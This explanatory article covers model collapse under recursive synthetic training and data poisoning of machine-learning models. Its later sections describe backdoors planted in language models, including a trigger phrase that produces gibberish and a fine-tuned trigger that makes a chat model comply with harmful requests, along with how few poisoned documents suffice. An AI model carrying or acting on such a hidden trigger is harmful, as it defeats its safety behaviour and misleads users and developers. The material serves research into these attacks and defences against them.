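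Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the bias, so the expected variance stays the same from one generation to the next. Individual runs still collapse because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a variance that rises by 10 percent and then falls by 10 percent ends at 99 percent of its starting value. Most runs shrink, while a few with a very large variance keep the average up. With 100 readings, the median run keeps roughly 36 percent of its variance after 100 generations. Under maximum likelihood, which divides by n, the median is about 13 percent and the average is 37 percent.

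In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) simulated refitting a bell curve to 100 samples per generation, and its standard deviation tended to zero in all 25 runs. They found that the number of generations this takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so a curve refitted to a million samples each time would last for something like a million generations. Their result assumes that each fit is nearly as good as the data allows, and under that assumption collapse is no practical worry. In a similar simulation, *ForTIFAI* (2025) added random noise to each estimate, and the curve collapsed much faster.

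Rare words disappear in a similar way. Suppose a word occurs once in a text of n words, and a program writes a new text of the same length by drawing words according to their frequencies in the old one. The chance that the word is missing from the new text is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37 percent. For a word that occurred five times, it is below 1 percent. A word that drops out never returns, because its frequency is now zero. Suresh and colleagues found that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to its count in the original text.

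### The alarm over model collapse and the reply

Model collapse became widely known in July 2024, when *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They trace both stages to three kinds of error that build up as each model trains on the output of the one before. Finite samples miss rare cases. A model may be unable to represent the true pattern, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also not find the best model.

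For the repeated bell curve with the unbiased formula, they prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, and that the average squared distance between the fitted curve and the original data grows without limit. The mean also moves in each generation by a small random step whose average square is σ²/n, and these steps add up. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this drift, not the loss of rare cases, makes the average distance grow. The later *Author Correction* (2025) to the Nature paper only fixes a wrong symbol in the description of the theory.

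In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model 64 tokens at a time and had it write the next 64, until they had a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. When they used no real articles after the first generation, perplexity on real text worsened from about 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation.

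The perplexity figures are milder than the jackrabbit example suggests. OPT-125m scored 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later models had kept most of what the articles taught the first one. The generation method may also have worsened the result. The team used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, so it favours common phrases over rare ones from the start.

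Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each generation's data replaces everything before it. Old web pages do not vanish when a chatbot writes new ones. The effect of keeping old data is easiest to see in the estimate of a single number, such as the clinic's mean blood sugar. Let m₀ be the true mean, mₖ the estimate in generation k, and eₖ the random error in that generation's new batch of readings, whose average square is v. If each batch replaces the last, then

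mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + eₖ

and after k generations the average squared error is kv. If the data accumulates instead, mₖ is the average of k equal batches. The first k − 1 batches have an average of mₖ₋₁, and the new one has an average of mₖ₋₁ + eₖ, so

mₖ = [(k − 1) × mₖ₋₁ + mₖ₋₁ + eₖ] / k = mₖ₋₁ + eₖ/k

The average squared error is now v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²). The sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, for any k. After ten generations, the error is 10v with replacement and 1.55v with accumulation.

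Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In that case, v equals σ²d / (T − d − 1), where d is the number of inputs, T the number of examples added in each generation and σ² the variance of the noise. If the training set grows at the same rate but the latest model generates all of it, the error still rises without limit, though only as fast as the logarithm of the number of generations.

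They also trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories. When they replaced the training data with each new generation's stories, the loss rose steadily, and an eighth-generation model wrote of "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they added the new stories to the existing data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. OpenAI's models had written the "real" data in this experiment, which matters little for the mathematics but means that the data poorly represents the variety of the web. A model that generates shapes of drug molecules behaved much like the language models. In an image model trained on 200,000 photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The later faces still differed in major respects such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

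Adding synthetic data can increase a model's error even when the error stays bounded. In the example of the mean, the first estimate used only real readings and had an error of v. Adding nine batches of synthetic readings raised that error by about 55 percent, whereas nine more batches of real readings would have cut it to a tenth of v. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly argues that accumulation brings in too much synthetic data and leaves the final model worse than one trained purely on real data. Keeping the real data protects against runaway decline, but whoever adds synthetic data still has to show that it helps.

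### Can a small synthetic share do harm?

Researchers often disagree about collapse because they mean different things by it. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to an error that grows forever. In one experiment they describe, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can easily avoid several of the most prominent collapse scenarios, which assume that developers delete all their real data. Their paper shares two authors with the one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so its conclusion is not independent.

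Later papers warn that even tiny amounts of synthetic data can do harm. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof of "strong model collapse", in which a synthetic share of only 0.1 percent can stop generalisation from improving, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* likewise states that a small proportion can induce collapse. But improvement can stop without serious harm. If 1 percent of the clinic's readings are synthetic and these are on average 0.5 too low, the clinic's estimate of the mean will settle 0.005 below the true value. Collecting more readings in the same proportions cannot remove this error, though it is too small for a doctor to notice.

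Kang and colleagues tested the claim at a larger scale. If any synthetic text caps what a student can learn, then E, the loss that remains with unlimited data, should be higher for mixtures than for web text alone. They estimated that it was lower for every mixture, though they fitted their curves to fairly small models and covered only one generation. Textbooks did worse, which they consider largely consistent with the collapse theories. Their results therefore contradict the general claim but don't show that every kind of synthetic text is safe. Larger models may not be safer. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which larger models or datasets amplified collapse.

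Research on several rounds of training gives more reason for caution than the single-round studies do. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models kept their performance over one to three rounds when 10 to 20 percent of the data was synthetic, and that losses grew as the share rose towards 50 percent. Niklaus and colleagues' student models did best with well over half synthetic data. The results probably differ because of the number of rounds and the kind of synthetic text, since each of Niklaus and colleagues' documents was rephrased from a real page.

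Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine when synthetic data harms a model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* analyses networks of models that learn from one another's output. Whether a model collapses depends on whether a chain of training data connects it to models that have no stable source of information. A model trained entirely on another model's output can be safe if that other model learns only from stable sources. This fits the ordinary practice of training a student model on the output of a teacher that was itself trained mostly on human writing. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* shows that diffusion models, the kind used to generate images, drift away from the real data even when a fixed share of their training data in every round is fresh and real. The error from cutting off the process of adding and removing noise, which has to stop at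 some point, is enough to cause this drift.

### Inherited bias, wrong facts and lost rare cases

The bell curve loses variety through bad luck in sampling, which larger samples reduce. A teacher's systematic errors are different, because a larger sample reproduces them more faithfully. Suppose 12 percent of the clinic's patients have diabetes, but every generator it trains produces 10 percent too few cases. If each generation trains only on the last one's output, the rate after ten generations is 12 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 4.2 percent. Now suppose that a share α of each training set is fresh real data. If b is the proportion of cases that the generator misses, the rate in the training set settles at

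true rate × α / [1 − (1 − α)(1 − b)]

The figure is 10.9 percent when half the data is real and 6.3 percent when a tenth is. Fresh data stops the decline but doesn't remove the bias. When real data is scarce, the remaining bias is larger than the 10 percent that a single generation would add.

The same thing can happen with social biases. A teacher model that usually writes about doctors as men will pass on that tendency, and its student may exaggerate it. Labels can also spread distortions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier work on feedback loops in which models' outputs become annotations in later datasets, amplifying the models' distortions. There is little evidence from large-scale pretraining. Kang and colleagues name inherited bias and factual error as risks of synthetic data, but they tested for neither, and the loss they measured is a poor indicator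 of both.

Factual errors are most likely when a model writes from memory. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on textbook-style synthetic data, acknowledged limited factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination. Such errors are hard to spot when the writing is fluent. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes language models that stay fluent through repeated training while becoming less factually accurate. Readers tend to trust well-written text, and many automatic quality filters tend to pass it. For example, a polished paragraph with the wrong insulin dose would pass a simple check that would reject a garbled story.

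A developer could also easily miss the loss of rare cases because it may barely change the average error rate. If a diagnostic model's error rate rises from 10 to 50 percent for a group that makes up 1 percent of patients, and stays at 10 percent for everyone else, the overall rate rises only to 10.4 percent. Shumailov and colleagues stress that improbable events often concern marginalised groups, and even Schaeffer and colleagues, who consider the general alarm overblown, regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. According to theoretical work cited in *SynthSentry*, repeated training removes the rare end of the distribution instead of thinning the whole distribution evenly.

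### What decides the outcome

The strongest evidence supports using real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes two ways to do this, keeping all earlier data or adding new real data in every round. Keeping old data costs less, and it may be enough for a bell curve that never changes. But the world does change. If a clinic keeps its patient table from 2020 and adds only synthetic patients, its data will not include a drug that doctors began to prescribe in 2025.

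Filtering works best on the material that goes into the generator. In one of DatologyAI's experiments, models trained half on good web pages and half on rephrased versions of the same pages answered 49.2 percent of test questions correctly. The figure was 48.6 percent when the rephrased half came from poor pages, and 45.6 percent when those poor pages were not rephrased. Niklaus and colleagues similarly found that replacing half of a good web dataset with rephrased poor pages raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99. Rephrasing can therefore make a lot of poor text useful, though good pages remain the better starting point.

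Filtering synthetic output is riskier. A unit test that rejects faulty code adds information from outside the generator, but a filter that keeps whatever looks most typical removes information, and would discard a 104-year-old patient's record along with the typing errors. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites evidence that such biased selection can speed up collapse.

Varied synthetic text can be more useful for training than text that follows the prompt consistently. Niklaus and colleagues compared two generators of the same size on the mathematics prompt. Qwen 3 always followed the instructions and produced a problem and a solution. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68 percent of the time, but its texts varied far more in length and wording. Averaged over the four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text scored 16.55, and those trained on Qwen 3's scored 14.49.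 Variety may not be the whole explanation, because SmolLM2's own training had included rewriting tasks. Across generators, the correlation between rigid formatting and scores was only weak to moderate, at −0.29.

Whether synthetic text contains anything new depends on how it is generated. DatologyAI trained one group of student models on 20 billion tokens of real text, a second group on half of that text repeated twice, and a third on the same half plus continuations written by another model. The groups answered 46.2, 45.5 and 46.2 percent of the test questions correctly. The continuations seem to have made up for the missing 10 billion tokens, but the model that wrote them had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and its continuations could include information from that text. If the clinic fits a generator to its own 2,000 patients, the generator has no such additional source. It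 can produce a million synthetic rows, but they will contain no more evidence about diabetes than the original 2,000 did. A generator trained on another hospital's records might add some evidence if that hospital's patients are similar enough.

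## How does corrupted data degrade a model?

The simplest possible model predicts one number, the average of its training set. Suppose the set holds 990 honest values that average 50, and an attacker adds ten values of 1,050. The new average is

(990 × 50 + 10 × 1,050) / 1,000 = 60

so a poison rate of 1 percent has raised the prediction by a fifth. The median, the middle value when all are in order, barely moves. It used to lie between the 495th and 496th honest values and now lies between the 500th and 501st. It would lie there even if the planted values were a million each.

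Suppose instead that the ten extra values come from a faulty instrument, and each is 1,000 above or below 50 with equal chance. These errors tend to cancel out, so on average they leave the mean at 50, though they typically move it by about 3. The contrast with planted values grows with the size of the training set. If 1 percent of 100,000 values have random errors of this size, the mean typically moves by about 0.3, while the same share of planted values still moves it by 10. An instrument that happened to read 1,000 too high every time would do as much damage as the attacker.

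The mean is vulnerable because it minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so each value pulls on it in proportion to its distance. A value 1,000 away pulls 100 times as hard as a value 10 away. The median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so every value pulls on it equally. Ordinary training is more like the mean, because examples the model predicts badly usually change the parameters more than examples it predicts well. Some robust training methods limit the effect of badly predicted examples.

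### What attackers want and what they change

Some attackers want to make a model worse overall. A saboteur at the clinic might corrupt the patient table until the model misdiagnoses all kinds of patients, and the clinic would notice as soon as it tested the model on patients it had set aside. A targeted attack changes the answer for one particular case, such as making the model miss diabetes in a single 58-year-old but diagnose everyone else correctly. A backdoor, like the one for the referral code K7, changes the answer for every input that contains its trigger. Triggers can be subtle, and Li and colleagues list whole sentences and writing styles among those that researchers have used in text.

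The crudest way to pursue any of these aims is to flip labels, for example by changing "diabetes" to "no diabetes" in existing rows. How many errors this causes depends on which rows are changed. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that cause the most errors.

An attacker who can't access the existing records may still be able to add new ones. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, give the example of malware detectors, whose developers often collect training samples from web repositories and decoy computers. Anyone who writes malware can therefore add samples to the training data.

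The least conspicuous method is the clean-label attack, which alters examples but not their labels. Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to mistake one photograph of a plane for a bird. Adding that photograph to the training set with the label "bird" would work, but anyone checking the labels could spot it. Instead, the attacker makes changes to real photographs of birds that are too small for a person to notice. These changes are chosen so that training on the altered photographs shifts the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabelled plane would. Researchers call this gradient matching.

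### The attacker's problem

The attacker controls some of the data but not the training, and so has to predict what training will do with the planted examples. This makes the task an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Let H be the honest data, Z the planted examples, w the model's parameters and L the training error. A measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

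the Z that minimises A(w\*), where w\* is the w that minimises L(w; H and Z)

The developer solves the inner problem by training the model, and the attacker solves the outer one by choosing Z. For a targeted attack, A is the model's error on the target, counting the attacker's wrong label as correct. For general degradation, A falls as the model makes more errors on ordinary data. For a backdoor, A covers inputs with the trigger, and the attacker also needs the model to behave normally on other inputs.

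The problem is easy to solve for the average. Ten planted values of size v give a mean of 49.5 + v/100, so an attacker who wants the model to predict 60 solves 49.5 + v/100 = 60 and gets v = 1,050. Neural networks have no such formula, and testing a single choice of Z exactly means training a whole model, so attackers use approximations. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some attacks that treat most of the network as fixed and others that estimate how the planted data would change the parameters.

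### From spam filters to street signs

Researchers first studied attacks on machine learning in spam filters. Some attackers disguised their spam, while others corrupted the training data so that the filter would block legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues extended poisoning to support vector machines, which were then among the most popular classifiers. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them. The examples nearest the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine where it lies, so one well-placed example can move it.

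The team trained classifiers on only 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. To make the poison, they copied an image of one digit and gave it the other digit's label. They calculated which small change to its pixels would most increase the classifier's error on a separate set of 500 images, made that change and updated the classifier. They repeated this until the error stopped rising. The error rate was between 2 and 5 percent with the mislabelled copy in the training set, and between 15 and 20 percent after they changed its pixels. In both cases one training image in 101 was bad, so the increase came entirely from the pixel changes.

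Those figures come from selected runs, and results varied widely between runs because the training sets were small. The attacker also knew the learning method and all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues concede is generally unrealistic. They suggest a real attacker could use similar data instead, and they present their results as a worst case. The team also had to restrict how far the planted point could move from the rest of the data, because with a straight boundary, the simplest kind, the possible damage grows without limit as the point moves away, as it does with the mean.

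An error rate of 20 percent is easy to notice, but an attacker can poison a model in ways that are harder to detect. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise American street signs, using poisoned examples that taught it to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign if the stop sign had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1 percentage point, so a buyer who tested it on photographs without stickers would have had little reason to reject it.

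Gu and colleagues explain the result by imagining two networks, one that classifies signs and one that overrides the first when it detects the sticker. The attacker can't add a second network, because the buyer specifies the design, but training can fit both jobs into the parameters of one network. Neural networks normally learn to treat some inputs differently because of a particular feature. The backdoor also survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which the network's accuracy was 25 percent lower on average on images with the trigger.

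Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays another company to train a model or downloads a finished one. An attacker in that position can change the whole training procedure, and so has more power than someone who plants a few web pages. Gu and colleagues still mostly used poisoned examples, and later researchers have planted backdoors in language models through the training data alone.

### Why small amounts should do little damage

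Theorists describe a poisoned training set as a mixture. If P is the distribution of honest data, Q the distribution of poison and e the poison rate, each training example comes from

(1 − e)P + eQ

In the opening example, the mean of this mixture is (1 − e) × 50 + e × 1,050, or 50 + 1,000e, so the prediction moves in proportion to the poison rate. If the clinic measures the model by its average squared error on honest values, the damage grows with the square of the poison rate. The poison adds (1,000e)² to that error, which is 25 at a poison rate of half a percent, 100 at 1 percent and 400 at 2 percent.

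The same rule applies to much more complicated models if their error changes smoothly with their parameters. Take a model with one parameter, w, whose error on honest data is lowest at w₀. Near that point the error curve looks like the bottom of a bowl, ½ × h × (w − w₀)², where h measures how sharply the bowl curves. Its slope at w is h × (w − w₀). If the error on the poisoned data has a slope of g there, training settles where the two slopes balance:

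(1 − e) × h × (w − w₀) + e × g = 0

For small e, this means that w − w₀ is about −e × g/h, so the parameter moves in proportion to e. The increase in the error on honest data is then

½ × h × (w − w₀)² ≈ e² × g² / (2h)

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove this for models with any number of parameters. In a smooth problem, the damage can contain only whole-number powers of the poison rate, e. The term in e disappears because the loss is flat at its minimum, so the e² term normally dominates, and halving the poison rate should cut the damage to a quarter.

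### What happened in language models

Halder and colleagues also trained language models, and the damage did not follow this rule. They used five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, and trained them on English web text. Each poisoned sequence looked like a chat in which the user typed one odd character ten times. The assistant replied either with random characters or with a French translation of the beginning of an English document. For each poison rate, the team compared the poisoned model with a clean one of the same design, trained on the same number of tokens. They measured the damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

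damage = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

This roughly followed a power law, C × e^a, but the exponent a was not a whole number. It started near 1, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones as training went on. At the end of the planned training, it was higher for larger models.

The exponent a matters most when someone extrapolates from large poison rates to small ones. Suppose a rate of 10 percent raises perplexity by 5 percent. If a is 2, a rate of 0.1 percent should raise it by 0.0005 percent. If a is 1.2, the increase should be 0.02 percent, which is 40 times as much but still a tiny loss of general quality. An exponent close to 0 would mean that the damage hardly depends on the amount of poison. That can't remain true as the rate approaches zero, because a model without poison has no damage.

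Two features of the experiment make the figures harder to interpret. Each pair of models trained on the same number of tokens, so poison replaced some clean text, and that alone probably lowers quality slightly, in proportion to e. The odd characters at the start of each poisoned sequence may have limited the damage, because a model could learn to predict gibberish only after those characters. Unmarked gibberish might therefore do more damage to its ordinary predictions.

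### The heavy-tail explanation

If smooth problems can't produce such exponents, some part of the problem must not be smooth. Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Hospital bills, for example, are heavy-tailed because a few very expensive patients account for much of the total.

Suppose the clinic wants to estimate its average bill and protects itself from planted values by counting every bill above some cap, τ, as if it equalled τ. A low cap limits what an attacker can do but ignores much of the cost of the most expensive honest patients. A high cap does the reverse. If the share of bills above any large amount u falls as 1/u^q, the error in the average is roughly

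A / τ^(q − 1) + B × e × τ

where A and B are constants. The first term is the honest cost that the cap removes, and the second is the influence of the poison. The best cap balances the two. It is proportional to 1/e^(1/q), and at that cap the squared error grows as

e^(2 − 2/q)

The damage is proportional to e when q is 2 and to e^1.5 when q is 4. As the tail gets thinner, q rises and the exponent approaches 2, the value for smooth problems. The exponent is fractional because the best cap depends on the poison rate. With a fixed cap, the poison's influence would be proportional to e.

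Halder and colleagues argue that limiting a language model's training time has a similar effect to capping its training text, which nobody does. Training quickly adjusts the combinations of parameters that strongly affect the error and slowly adjusts the others, which are still only partly learned when the run stops. A longer run learns more from the clean data, but it also gives the poison more time to affect the slow combinations, where a small influence can change the parameters a lot.

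Their theory also predicts more damage when data is scarce. If every feature appears in thousands of clean examples, the poison is diluted everywhere, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to (e × τ)². If a feature appears only two or three times, a single poisoned example can dominate it. The poison rate then determines how many features are hit, but the effect on each is undiluted, so the contribution is proportional to e × τ². For q = 2, this lowers the exponent from 1 to 0.5, and halving the poison rate cuts the damage by only about 29 percent. Simulations of the simplified model matched both predictions.

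The link to real language models is much weaker. The exact results apply to a simplified model in which each example involves only one feature. The argument about training time requires several assumptions that the team has not tested, and they present it as one plausible mechanism. They found signs of the required heavy tail in a language model, but it had only 168 million parameters. A simpler explanation is that the damage is the sum of a term in e and a term in e², which can look like a fractional power over a narrow range. Halder and colleagues considered a term in e, which appears when training stops early, and concluded that it could not account for the larger models. Their poison rates were also higher than in typical backdoor studies, and they warn that the law may not hold for very small amounts of poison.

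### Why some targets are much harder to attack

All these results concern average quality, which is a poor guide to the effect of targeted attacks. In a smooth problem, the average damage is proportional to the square of e, but the parameters and the model's output for a single input change in proportion to e itself. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the loss of average quality may be too small to measure, while the model still misclassifies a patient close to the boundary between "diabetes" and "no diabetes".

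Xu and colleagues measured how much the success of a poisoning attack depends on its target. They took 100 photographs of planes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and tried to make a classifier put each one into each of the nine wrong categories. They used gradient matching to alter 1 percent of the 50,000 training images and repeated each attack eight times. The average success rate was about 79 percent, but results varied widely. The attack succeeded every time for about 59 percent of the 900 combinations of photograph and wrong category, and less than 40 percent of the time for 17 percent of them.

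The easy targets were mostly images that were hard for the model to learn. To measure how hard an image was to learn, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and checked whether they classified it correctly after each of 40 passes over the data. Attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time on the 50 planes that clean models classified correctly most often, compared with 94 percent on the 50 they classified correctly least often. One car that clean models got right 99.9 percent of the time was misclassified as intended in only 22 percent of attacks. Another car was misclassified as intended in 99 percent of attacks, but clean models almost always got that one wrong anyway.

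The finished model's confidence did not show which images were vulnerable. In one test, attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time on one group of plane images and 91 percent of the time on another, although the model's average confidence was above 99.8 percent for both. The two groups could be told apart only by how consistently the models had classified the images during training.

Attacks on difficult targets needed more poison, and beyond a certain point adding more helped little. With 0.1 percent of the training set poisoned, attacks on ten easy images succeeded 70 percent of the time. Attacks on ten hard images did not reach 70 percent until 1.5 percent of the set was poisoned, and raising that to 5 percent increased their success rate only to 73 percent.

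Most real attacks would probably succeed less often than even the rates for hard images suggest. The attacker in these experiments knew the training data, the network's design and the training procedure, and Xu and colleagues note that attacks become much less effective when the attacker has to practise on a substitute model. The attacker also altered existing images, which is easier than adding new ones because it reduces the amount of clean data. The method for finding easy targets failed on TinyImageNet, a harder collection with 200 categories and only 500 training images in each. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 66 percent of the time on the images that the method rated hardest to attack, and 25 percent of the time on those it rated easiest.

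## How few poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour?

Planting a backdoor in a language model can take far less poisoned data than noticeably lowering its general quality. Halder and colleagues found that the loss of quality depends on the poisoned share of the training set. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that backdoors also depend on this share. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If backdoors need a fixed share, large models are well protected because they train on so much text.

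### 72 models and a gibberish backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as many tokens per parameter, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training set, and they trained every version three times with different random seeds.

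The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it at any point in pretraining, while a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests often becomes measurable only after fine-tuning. They gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

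With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250, it worked at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Continuations without the trigger stayed normal. The poison in the largest model amounted to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016 percent

The same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text per poisoned document but was no better protected.

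The results were similar but not identical across model sizes. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, published curves showing that 250 poisoned documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and the three larger models' by roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

The minimum could be lower than 250, which was the smallest number that worked out of the three the team tried. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, text after the trigger began to degrade once the models had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, compared with about 150 to 250 in the smallest model. The failed runs with 100 documents may therefore have ended just before the larger models would have started to learn the backdoor.

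### Why the number can matter more than the share

Suppose a simple program predicts what follows a phrase by counting what followed it in the training text. If the phrase appears only in 250 poisoned documents, where it is always followed by gibberish, the program will always predict gibberish after it. This is true whether the rest of the training set contains 12 billion tokens or 260 billion, because text that doesn't contain the phrase doesn't affect the counts for it.

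Now suppose the phrase also appears once in every billion tokens of clean text, always with a normal continuation. The program's estimate of the chance of gibberish is then

250 / (250 + 12) = 95 percent with 12 billion clean tokens

250 / (250 + 260) = 49 percent with 260 billion

The share of poisoned documents matters when the trigger also appears in clean text, because those clean documents show the trigger without the hidden behaviour, and their number grows with the training set. An attacker who can choose a very rare trigger avoids this problem.

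A neural network learns in small steps, so it needs more than one poisoned example to learn a backdoor. Each poisoned example moves the model a little further towards the backdoor. Clean examples don't systematically move it back, because text that never contains the trigger barely constrains the model's response to it. The earlier rule that a low poison rate shifts a parameter only slightly therefore doesn't apply to that response, since the rule assumes that clean data holds the parameter in place.

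This argument is a simplification. A network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so clean training can still disturb a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text they train on. If so, the number of poisoned documents needed might stay constant partly by coincidence, because model size and data increased together. Extra runs with the two smaller models help to separate these effects. When the team kept the model the same and varied the amount of clean text fourfold, the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

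### Switching languages and obeying harmful requests

Producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy its developers had saved halfway through training and released. They varied the poison rate in the resumed training from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the rate. A phrase that looked similar to the trigger did not set off the backdoor.

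The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell into the same training batch. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch, so crowding the examples together gives it fewer adjustments towards the backdoor. The researchers hypothesise that this explains the difference, and they expect real attackers' documents to be spread too thinly for the effect to matter.

The fine-tuning experiments tested a more harmful behaviour, which was complying with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to do this and to refuse such requests when the trigger was absent. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the trigger worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

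The clean data in these experiments was of two kinds. For every poisoned example, the training set contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest was ordinary questions with ordinary answers, and the team increased only this second kind a hundredfold. The result therefore shows that adding unrelated examples barely weakens a backdoor, but the experiments didn't test the effect of adding thousands of further refusals.

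### Does the result hold in other experiments?

*SilentCall* (2026) repeated the comparison between the number and share of poisoned examples for a backdoor in an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. The experiment used 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, each with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the trigger worked at least 90 percent of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded. With the smallest amount of clean data, 750 was borderline even though it made up 49 percent of the training set. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

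These runs support the claim that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. They also show that the number needed can be several times 250. Near the threshold, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the random seed. Clean examples taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. An attacker who added more poisoned than clean examples risked producing a model that misbehaved without the trigger, which would be easy to catch.

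*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports much smaller numbers for a method that trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needed at least 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, and one with 7 billion needed 15. This suggests that larger models can be easier to poison, but the 15-example result comes from only three runs. Across these experiments, the number needed ranged from 15 to about 1,000, depending on the behaviour and the training method. "Near-constant" can therefore only describe the effect of model size when everything else stays the same.

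### False claims that need no trigger

An attacker who wants to change what a model tells everyone about vaccines cannot rely on a rare trigger. The poisoned documents have to compete with the large amount of text about vaccines already on the web, much of it accurate. In a January 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, examined this risk for medical models trained on unverified web text.

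Researchers quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* report replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 generated articles and cost five US dollars. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, adds that the poisoned model's scores on standard language tests did not change. A hospital that chose a model by those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

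The effect was far weaker than the gibberish backdoor's, even though the poison contained more than twice as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The counterexamples in clean text may partly explain this. But the two experiments measured different things in different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

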